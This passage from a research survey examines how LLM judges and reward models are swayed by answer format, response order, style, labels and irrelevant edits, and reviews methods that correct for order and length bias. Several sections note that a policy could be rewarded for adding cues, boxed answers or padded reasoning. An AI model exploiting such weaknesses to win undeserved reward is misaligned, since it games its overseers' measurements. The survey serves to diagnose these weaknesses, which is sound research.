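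They trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the consensus, and estimated that this would cut the number of calls per item from five to about two. That estimate applies the classifier's 69% success rate on stable items to all items. On tasks with ratings, where the original wording matched the consensus only 44% of the time, their figures imply about three calls. They recommend a single wording for yes-or-no tasks, where the original wording matched the consensus 94.7% of the time. But kappa was low on those tasks too, so part of the match may arise because one answer is much more common.

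### When scores and comparisons conflict

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's scores contradict its pairwise choices. Each judge scored responses individually from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The results conflicted if the higher-scoring response didn't win the comparison, or if two responses with equal scores didn't tie. Llama 3.1 70B gave conflicting results on 23.3% of pairs, GPT-4o on 28.0% and Llama 3.2 3B on 36.7%.

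Some of these conflicts are not outright contradictions. A judge may give two good responses a 4 each and still prefer one when comparing them directly. The pairwise procedure also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the verdict, so position bias can create conflicts even if the scores are sound.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* found a similar gap. When comparing two responses, its two judges often picked a winner even though the responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, so a comparison can make a negligible difference look decisive.

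*TrustJudge* recovers some of the lost detail by using the probability the judge assigns to each possible score. A judge might give one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally receive a 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. The method also has the judge score on a 100-point scale, then converts the scores back. Together, these changes reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Rounding therefore causes some of the conflicts, but many remain.

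A 100-point scale is also less precise than it looks. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 responses in five formats. The 0–100 scale distinguished responses about as well as 7 to 12 equally used levels would. With a yes-or-no format, several responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, so the choice of the best one was mostly random. Yet when the researchers trained 66 models on data selected using these formats, they could not tell which format had produced the better training data.

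The scale can also shift the general level of the scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 120 judge designs and found that the scale alone could move toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Prompt detail mattered least of the design choices, with an average effect of 0.10 points. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale.

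The answer format may also affect how much a judge's verdicts change when the same test is repeated. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the judge's setup while keeping the responses fixed. Run-to-run variation was 2.0% to 7.0% in setups that asked only for a label. The study's main figure for this variation was still 19.3% after it counted the slightest preferences as ties.

### Does the format change the judgment or only its expression?

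In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examine the internal workings of five open-weight models and argue that a judge reaches one judgment but expresses it badly in some formats, rather than judging differently depending on the format. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar.

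They hypothesized that a model has a shared core that evaluates the text, followed by an output stage that differs between formats. They tested this on grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, restaurant and business reviews, and the quality of responses from RewardBench. Each task had one version that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and another that asked for a label such as "Yes" or "No".

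They first identified the internal connections that the model's judgment depends on. For each task, they paired inputs that deserved opposite ratings and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the model's expected rating. They then ran the model on one input of a pair and set the most important connections to the values they had on the other input. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, setting at most 200 connections this way recovered nearly all of the difference in rating, while setting random connections recovered almost none.

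The shared core consists of the connections that matter for both ratings and labels. When Feldhus and colleagues switched off its components, the models' judgments collapsed. The models also lost general knowledge, but in four of the five, the loss was usually smaller than when the same number of random components were switched off. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the core, and to about 20% after random removals. Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the core, and to 56% after random removals. In that model, judgment and knowledge seem to depend on many of the same components.

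The most direct test transferred a judgment from one format to the other. Researchers recorded the core's activity while the model gave a high rating, then inserted that activity while the same model labelled an input it would normally reject. If the core carries a judgment that both formats can use, the label should become positive. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Response quality |
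|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

\* At most 26 pairs.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the result strongly supports a judgment shared across formats. The model always answered with a label and never with the number 5, so the output stage was translating the judgment into its own format. For the other models, most transfers failed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to output stages that don't work with activity from another format, especially when several labels compete. They acknowledge that the core's activity could also depend on the format, so the same components may be at work in both cases but represent the judgment differently.

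Two further experiments leave this question open. Transfers from labels to ratings usually raised the expected rating slightly, but in all but two combinations of model and task, they raised the final rating to 4 or 5 on fewer than 7% of pairs. The researchers also extracted an average direction in the core's activity that separates high ratings from low ones. Adding the direction from grammar ratings to Qwen2.5-7B during the entailment task raised its average rating from 2.75 to 4.94, so ratings on different tasks seem to share a representation. But a direction extracted from yes-or-no similarity answers raised similarity ratings by at most half a point in any model. This could be because the output stage is fragile or because the model represents the judgment differently when the format changes.

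The inputs were also clear cases, such as one-star and five-star reviews. Formats are most likely to conflict on middling cases, where "3 out of 5" and "No" can both accurately express the same opinion.

Reading the judgment directly from inside the model brought only modest gains, so the output stage is probably not spoiling a much better internal judgment. On RewardBench, the correlation between Gemma-3-27B's ratings and human labels was 0.522 for the number it gave, 0.537 for a reading taken from inside the model, and 0.542 for the expected rating calculated from its output probabilities. The expected rating beat the plain number in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the results from *TrustJudge*: a single number loses some of the information in the model's judgment, and the output probabilities often contain enough to recover it.

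None of these experiments asked a model to choose between two responses, so they can't explain why scores conflict with comparisons. In a comparison, one response may expose an error or omission in the other, which can change the judgment itself, sometimes rightly.

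## Which irrelevant changes to the responses move the score?

Adding quotation marks or a stray web link to the responses barely affects most reward models and LLM judges. Formatting, length, paraphrasing and labels such as "written in 2025" can have much larger effects, especially when the worse response gets the feature that raises the score. But some of these changes may be relevant, since a longer or better organized response is sometimes better.

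### Altering the items of a benchmark

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by altering items from RewardBench, each of which has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Their 28 transformations fall into three families. Templates make fixed changes, such as adding quotation marks or the phrase "and true is true". Natural noise includes typos, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back. Domain-specific changes target code, mathematics and safety prompts.

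They tested ten models near the top of RewardBench in December 2024, seven of them reward models and three LLM judges. The table shows how often three of the ten preferred the better response before and after some of the changes.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
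| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Comment "# bad" on every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" on the better program, "# good" on the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The comments in the last two rows have no effect when the programs run. If both programs carry the same comment, the ranking hardly changes. If the comments differ, Skywork-Reward 8B prefers the worse program 78% of the time, and all ten models lose at least 35 points of accuracy. A test that makes the same change to both responses can therefore miss a cue that a policy could add to its responses to raise its score.

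These figures show only the net change in accuracy, so they can understate how many verdicts changed. The accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 71% to 83% after Wu and colleagues appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true", so at least 12% of its verdicts must have changed. Some transformations also changed the scores a lot while leaving the ranking mostly intact, and those score changes could still destabilize reinforcement learning.

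Of the seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Several of the models started within a point of each other, so even small changes in accuracy could reorder them. A narrow lead on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

### A format that gave away the right answer

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong solution has it under the heading "# Answer". In one problem about an angle in a triangle inscribed in a circle, the correct solution has 76° in a box and the wrong one has 90° under the heading. A model could pick the correct solution by detecting the box, without following the geometry.

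Wu and colleagues exchanged the two formats and left the mathematics alone. To see what this does, let q be the correct solution's lead when both solutions use the same format, and let f be the extra score a model gives to a boxed answer. The correct solution's lead is then

q + f with the original formats, and q − f after the exchange.

If q is 0.5 and f is 0.8, the lead goes from 1.3 to −0.3 and the verdict flips. As with position bias, the cue determines the verdict when its effect is larger than the quality difference the model detects.

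Skywork-Reward 8B's accuracy fell the most of the ten models, from 95% to 73%. Eight others lost between 2 and 19 points, and InternLM2 20B gained a point. Correct solutions scored lower without their boxes and wrong solutions scored higher with them, as one would expect if the models had learned the format. If Skywork-Reward 8B's preference for boxes is about the same size on every problem, its accuracy with matching formats would lie between 73% and 95%, so the original score overstated its mathematical ability.

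### Does a paraphrase keep the meaning?

Exchanging the answer formats leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it is less certain that paraphrasing preserves the meaning. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the prompt and both responses, and checked a small number of the results by hand. For back-translation, transcription and word deletion, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 between embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the original and altered texts. That requirement is loose, since in one of their examples speech software turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".

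A faithful paraphrase can also change which response is better. If the worse response is clumsy or slightly off-topic, a capable model may fix those flaws while rewording it. If the two responses differ only in a subtle detail, rewording may remove that detail. So some of the 8 to 16 points that the models in the table lost could be reasonable changes of verdict. Wu and colleagues kept the original labels, so people would have to compare the paraphrased pairs again to show how many.

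Some other transformations test more than invariance. One places the better response above the prompt and tells the model to ignore that text. This lowered URM-Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87% to 44%, possibly because the better response then looked like a copy of text the model was told to ignore. Another encodes the prompt with a cipher, so a model may fail because it is bad at deciphering.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' preferences persisted after paraphrasing on a benchmark where the better response meets a particular user's requirements. The responses in each pair therefore differ in content, and that kind of difference is more likely to survive rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead used the reward model's own gradients to search for a paraphrase that would reverse a correct verdict, with up to 15 rounds of edits. This kind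 of search estimates how badly a reward model can fail, which matters if a policy is being optimized against it, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewording will change the verdict.

### Giving the cue to the worse response

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark in which irrelevant cues favor the worse response. It covers 12 cues and starts from 500 pairs of responses with human preferences for each cue. For a cue such as a confident tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes it from the preferred response and adds it to the rejected one, changing as little else as possible. Other cues need no rewriting. For example, a sentence in the prompt may state that 90% of people prefer the rejected response.

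Their bias sensitivity rate measures how often a cue spoils a correct verdict:

rate = verdicts that go from correct to wrong / verdicts that were correct before

A low rate is good. The rate leaves out pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, to separate bias from lack of ability. It also leaves out judgments that changed from wrong to correct, which Zhou and colleagues report separately.

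| Judge | Correct before | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3,112 of 4,504 | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,777 of 4,504 | 384 | 291 | 10.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 2,494 of 3,004 | 288 | 243 | 11.4% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's changes are overwhelmingly in the direction of the cue, and its accuracy falls by about 21 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy falls by only 2 points, because almost as many of its verdicts become correct as become wrong. 40% of Claude's wrong verdicts become correct, which a cue that helps the worse response should not cause, so much of its 10.2% is probably not due to the cues. For the Skywork model, the difference between the two directions is not statistically significant (p = 0.056).

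The way the researchers checked their rewrites may explain some of the improvements. After adding a cue to the text, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the new versions and kept only the pairs on which it agreed with the original human preference. Between 291 and 397 of every 500 pairs passed. This filter removes pairs in which rewriting reversed which response was better. But it also selects pairs whose rewritten versions are easy for a strong model to judge correctly, and the originals didn't have to pass the same check. It would also discard any pair on which the cue misled Gemini, so the benchmark may understate the effect of the strongest cues.

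Formatting reversed between 20% and 50% of correct verdicts in all seven reward models in the study. Citations and references to authorities reversed less than 13%. Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor guide to these rates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was as accurate as the Skywork model, at 83%, but its bias sensitivity rate was twice as high.

The results for gender and race are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the preferred response only, and this reversed 15% to 55% of the reward models' correct verdicts. That sentence is off-topic in an answer about decimals, for example, so a model could be penalizing irrelevance rather than reacting to gender or race. Testing an equally irrelevant sentence that doesn't mention identity would help separate the two explanations.

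### Labels the judge reacts to but rarely mentions

Labels in the prompt allow a cleaner test because the responses can stay the same. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "Response 1 was written by a human author" to the prompt. Six LLM judges compared 100 pairs of explanations from the Reddit forum ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. The judges saw each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time but the responses in the same order, so a constant position bias would largely cancel out.

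Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables show how much more often the judge picked the first response when it had the favored label. Changes in opposite directions cancel in that figure, so the true share of changed verdicts could be higher. The next table gives this difference for the stories in percentage points, followed by the share of explanations that mention the label.

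| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Human over LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% | 16 / 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% | 7 / 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% | 45 / 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% | 25 / 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% | 25 / 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% | 11 / 0% |

Judges also tended to favor older authors over younger ones. Gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. With 100 pairs, a shift of a few points represents only a few stories.

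On the factual explanations, the average shift was smaller (18 points, compared with 23 on the stories), and judges mentioned the labels more often (10% of the time, compared with 2%). But mentioning a label is a poor sign that it affected the choice. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons when judging the factual explanations, although exchanging the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. The judges were asked for a brief reason, so leaving out a label isn't necessarily concealment. A developer could not tell from the reasons which labels had affected the verdicts.

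The labels in this experiment were invented, so they carried no information about quality, but the judges could not detect this. Outside the experiment, a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and an expert's answer is more likely to be right, so it can be sensible to use such information when two answers are hard to tell apart. This justification is weaker for short stories, because a date is weak evidence of how well a story is written.

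Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used pairs of almost equally good summaries of the same document, which one language model wrote as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Five small judges then compared 1,000 pairs without labels, and again with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarization method. In another condition, the labels were credible-looking badges with no information about quality. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1.

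| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Labels exchanged | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split their choices fairly evenly, and none declared a tie, though the prompt allowed it. Adding any labels produced strong preferences. The judges kept choosing summary 1 even when the labels were swapped and the language-model label moved to summary 2, so a simple preference for that label can't explain the results. The extra text may have made them rely more on the summaries' numbering, although the researchers say they randomized the order. The experiment shows that labels can change verdicts on near-ties, but not that these judges trust one source more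 than another.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared the wording of explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they take as evidence of substantial rewriting. The size of this effect is doubtful. By their formula, a distance of 0.75 means that the embeddings of the two explanations have a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be strange for explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries.

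### Is style really irrelevant?

A reward model meant to predict what people like should take style into account, while a judge meant to identify correct answers should treat it as a clue at most. Much of the disagreement over "style bias" comes from confusing these two jobs. Some of it is factual, because nobody knows how much of people's preference for a style reflects real usefulness.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. Their main analysis covers 127,092 votes and accounts for which models wrote the responses. Using one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. These effects are modest, since 11% higher odds would raise the chance of winning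 an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 53%.

Adjusting the ranking for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS-120B, which formats its responses heavily, fell 48 places. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking matched independent tests of capability better than the raw one, as it should if style were irrelevant to quality. Length may partly reflect completeness, and lists may make an answer easier to use, so the adjustment could remove credit for real quality along with bias. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

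Reward models may exaggerate these preferences. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five reward models on pairs where human voters chose the response whose style people usually like less. The models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 51% of pairs. This test makes the models look worse than they are, because it includes only exceptions to people's usual preferences. Even a model that had learned exactly how much people like formatting would do badly on it.

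RM-Bench avoids this problem by pairing a correct response with a wrong one and varying the style of each. On its Easy setting, the correct response has the more elaborate style. On Normal, the styles match, and on Hard, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. However useful formatting may be, it can't justify preferring a wrong answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives these accuracies:

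| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, 40M version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shows how much style affects a model's scores. The gap is 47 points for the older Skywork model and only 4 for the newest one, which was trained on 40 million preference pairs. Size is clearly not the main reason, since Nemotron is more than 40 times as large and has a gap of 25 points. Better detection of errors probably explains part of the improvement, because formatting is less likely to change the ranking when a model clearly scores the wrong answer lower.

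Formatting can still sway reward models where correctness is less clear. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B scores 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard setting, but in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, which uses more open-ended prompts, attractive formatting reversed 20% of its correct verdicts. Some of those reversals may be defensible, since formatting can be part of what makes an open-ended response good.

Other recent tests also show weaknesses that differ between models. *HARVE* (2026) compared good responses with versions altered to win undeserved reward. Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the 20B model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration. When the alteration removed hedges such as "may", one 3B model preferred the good response only 21% of the time. This may partly be a failure to notice a relevant change, as in Chen and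 colleagues' experiment with edited scientific claims.

A reward model can also favor the style of a particular language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that this preference is associated with, on average, about 1% of the variation in how reward models rank responses, but with 4% to 16% for some models. The measure also reflects how common or predictable a text is, so style doesn't explain all of the association.

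Process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the whole, differ in which irrelevant changes move their scores most. *EST-PRM* (2026) applied changes that should not affect correctness to 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning. Scores from Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM moved most with changes in position, while those from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM moved most when the number of steps was inflated. A policy trained against either of the last two could therefore be rewarded for padding its reasoning, which a test of position alone would not reveal.

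## What can be corrected without retraining the judge?

Developers can cancel most of the effect of response order without retraining a judge, usually by getting a second verdict with the responses in the opposite order. Biases towards length or formatting are harder to correct, because verdicts alone don't show whether a judge overrates long responses or the long responses are better. Edits to a reward model's internal activity can weaken some of these biases, but have not yet removed other biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

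### Judging both orders

The simplest correction is to show the judge each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. If the judge reports probabilities, the developer can average them. If it gives only a letter, the developer keeps the verdict if the same response wins in both orders and records a tie otherwise. Either way, the number of calls doubles, so comparing every pair among eight responses takes 56 calls instead of 28.

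Swapping the order of the responses only cancels bias tied to position. The effects of length, formatting and tone remain because they move with the response. Calling a tie when the two orders give different verdicts also doesn't reveal which response the judge would prefer without position bias. With a judge as sensitive to order as Claude Haiku 4.5 was in *BayesJudge*, almost every comparison would end in a tie.

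*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the paper of the same name by Shi and colleagues) compared nine prompting and aggregation strategies on five judges from 2024 and 2025. The main results cover a plain prompt and four alternatives: judging both orders, scoring five criteria before the verdict, reasoning step by step, and combining all three. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and then on 200 from LLMBar.

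| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Criteria | Reasoning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
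| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Judging both orders raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench and lowered it by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar. Much of this contrast comes from how the study scores ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge that declares more ties can match more labels. Judging both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of ties from 4% to 13%. On LLMBar one response is always better, so every tie counts as an error, and the judge gets credit only for pairs it judges correctly in both orders. With only one order, it gets some of the order-dependent pairs right by luck. A developer who needs a winner could break each tie at random, which would return the expected accuracy to about the average of the two orders. The drop on LLMBar therefore doesn't mean that swapping made the judges worse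 at spotting the better response.

The combination produced the largest gains on MT-Bench, 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only these two gains stayed significant under both of the study's statistical tests after correction for multiple comparisons. Extra ties can't explain Claude's gain, since its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%. Step-by-step reasoning looks like the safest single change, because it needs only one call and didn't lower agreement in any of the ten cases. It may help current judges less, since many already reason before answering.

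A strategy that raises agreement with people can still strengthen a bias. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose, and scored their preference for formatting from −1 to 1. Judging both orders changed this score by at most 0.06. Reasoning lowered it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the combination raised it to 0.73. On pairs where one response added elaboration but no new facts, the combination moved GPT-4o from near neutrality (−0.04) to a clear preference for the longer response (0.28).

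### Estimating the order effect and subtracting it

Recording a tie discards information that a statistical model could use. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each judge favors a position and removes that amount from that judge's preferences.

They start from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that a judge prefers response i to response j equal the difference between their scores, s_i − s_j. Now let the judge give a bonus of b to whichever response comes first. If i comes first, the log-odds become (s_i + b) − s_j. If j comes first, they become s_i − (s_j + b). One formula covers both cases:

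logit p = s_i − s_j + a·b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers i, logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), and a is +1 when i comes first and −1 when it comes second. The formula has the same form as the one in *BayesJudge*, with b equal to 2β.

Take a pair with s_i − s_j = 0.5 and a judge with b = 1.

| | Log-odds | Probability of preferring i |
|---|---|---|
| i comes first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.818 |
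| i comes second | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.40 | 0.598 |
| Order effect removed | 0.5 | 0.622 |

The average is too close to one half because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1. Starting from 0.622, adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability by 0.195, while subtracting 1 lowers it by 0.245, so the two errors don't cancel. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the correct log-odds of (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, which is a probability of 0.622.

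Cai and colleagues prove that when b isn't zero, averaging probabilities weakens every real preference but never reverses one. The effect is minor when b is small. With a b of −4.7, which corresponds to Claude Haiku 4.5's result in *BayesJudge*, the same preference of 0.622 would average to 0.505. The better response would still be ahead, but it would take a very large number of verdicts to distinguish 0.505 from 0.5.

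Averaging also slightly distorts the gaps between responses. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. With b = 1, the averaged probabilities imply that A leads B by 0.80, B leads C by 0.80, and A leads C by 1.67. No set of scores can produce all three leads, because A's lead over C would have to be 1.60, the sum of the other two. The distortion matters little to a developer who only wants to pick the winner, but more to one who trains a reward model on the probabilities.

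### When can the order effect be estimated?

Estimating b requires comparisons that separate the order effect from differences in quality. If the comparisons link all the responses together, showing one pair in both orders is enough in principle. b is half the difference between that pair's two log-odds, which in the example is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.

A developer can correct for order without repeating any pair. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. If s is a response's score and b is the judge's bias toward the first response, the log-odds in favor of the first response are s_A − s_B + b, s_B − s_C + b and s_C − s_A + b. The scores cancel when we add these up, leaving 3b. Randomizing the order across many pairs will usually create such loops.

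The method fails when each model's responses always appear in the same position. If a developer always puts a new model's response first and the baseline's second, they can't tell whether the new model is better or the judge favors the first position, however many comparisons they collect in that order.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three datasets, with every pair shown in both orders. They then took the five judges most sensitive to order and discarded 95% of the swapped comparisons. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes. The corrected version remained stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time. The correction helps less when each pair already appears in both orders and b is small, because averaging then mostly shrinks all the scores by a similar factor.

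The model assumes that each judge has the same b for all pairs, but the results on close contests and different tasks make this doubtful. In simulations with 20,000 verdicts, the typical error in b was 0.039 when the assumption held and 0.114 when b varied strongly between pairs. Even with strong variation, the corrected ranking was better than one that ignored order. The model also leaves out ties, which made up 6.6% of the verdicts on Chatbot Arena.

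A judge without an order effect can still disagree with people, so *DIAL* also adjusts the judges' shared ranking using a limited number of human comparisons. This adjustment can fail for particular groups of prompts. On Chatbot Arena's non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the judges' overall ranking as a description of human preferences every time, but it never rejected a ranking based only on verdicts on those prompts.

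### Biases that verdicts cannot separate from quality

*DIAL* can isolate the effect of order because the same response can appear first in one comparison and second in another. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bias towards length cannot be estimated from verdicts alone, because a response's length is the same in every comparison. The same is true of any other fixed feature.

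They add a term for the feature to the model:

logit p = θ_i − θ_j + c(x_i − x_j) + κ

Here θ is quality, κ is the bonus for coming first, and response i comes first. The feature x is 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a plain one, and c is the extra credit the judge gives for elaboration. If θ rises by some amount for every elaborate response and c falls by the same amount, every probability stays the same.

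Suppose an elaborate response leads a plain one by 0.8 after the order effect is removed. The elaborate response could be better by 0.8 with an unbiased judge, or the two could be equally good with the judge biased by 0.8 toward the elaborate one. It could also be worse by 0.4, with a bias of 1.2 in its favor. Xu and colleagues confirmed this ambiguity on 48 sets of real verdicts. The model fitted the data equally well to four decimal places whatever value they chose for c, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

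Standard software still returns an estimate of c, because it assumes that quality and the feature are unrelated and attributes whatever they share to bias, so the correction is only as good as that assumption. Xu and colleagues tested the correction in an experiment where the assumption was true by design. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, added empty elaboration to some regardless of their accuracy, and asked 15 judges to find the five fully correct answers. The correction raised the share found from 50% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56% to 76% for GPT-4o-mini. Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five without it. For the biased judges, a majority vote over both orders did no better than plain win counts, at 61% each. Simply adjusting the scores for length did as well as the full model, at 85%.

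The same correction hurt performance where longer responses tended to be better. On SummEval's summaries, the share of the best responses found fell from 52% to 43%, and on Nectar, a set of ranked chat responses, it fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping when the correlation between quality and the feature reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup.

Outside information, such as a small set of trusted labels, can settle whether to apply a correction. The developer applies it only if the corrected verdicts match the labels at least as well as the original ones. With ten or more labels, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but these came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also rejected many useful corrections, accepting only 59% of them with 40 labels.

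The other option is to write a plain and an elaborate version of the same content and have the judge compare them. Quality cancels out, so the verdict measures c directly. With 40 such pairs, the data clearly favored some values of c over others, whereas the ordinary design gave no information about c at any sample size.

This design assigns the same quality to both versions, but the data can't show whether they are equally good. If the elaboration helps readers, the method will treat a justified preference as a bias. The feature also needs to be defined carefully. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every pair with equal content but penalized obvious padding, so correcting for word count would have targeted the wrong feature.

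### Architectures that ignore the order

A developer with access to a model's internals can change how it processes the input so that the order of the responses has no effect. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLM judges, order affects the result in two ways. The attention mechanism lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw information from other tokens, but a causal mask limits these to earlier tokens, so the second response can draw on the first but not the reverse. Position encoding adds information about where each token is, and the most common kind tends to favor nearby tokens.

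*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes PINE, a method that needs no training. PINE lets the two responses draw on each other while keeping the normal word order within each one. It also renumbers the positions. When tokens in response A draw on response B, PINE numbers them as if A came last, and when tokens in B draw on A, as if B came last.

PINE needs another rule for the text after both responses, including the verdict. It measures how much attention each response would receive from that text without position encoding, then places the response with more attention closer to the text. It averages attention over a response's tokens because summing the attention replaced the position bias with a length bias. None of these steps uses the original order, so the output is the same whichever response comes first.

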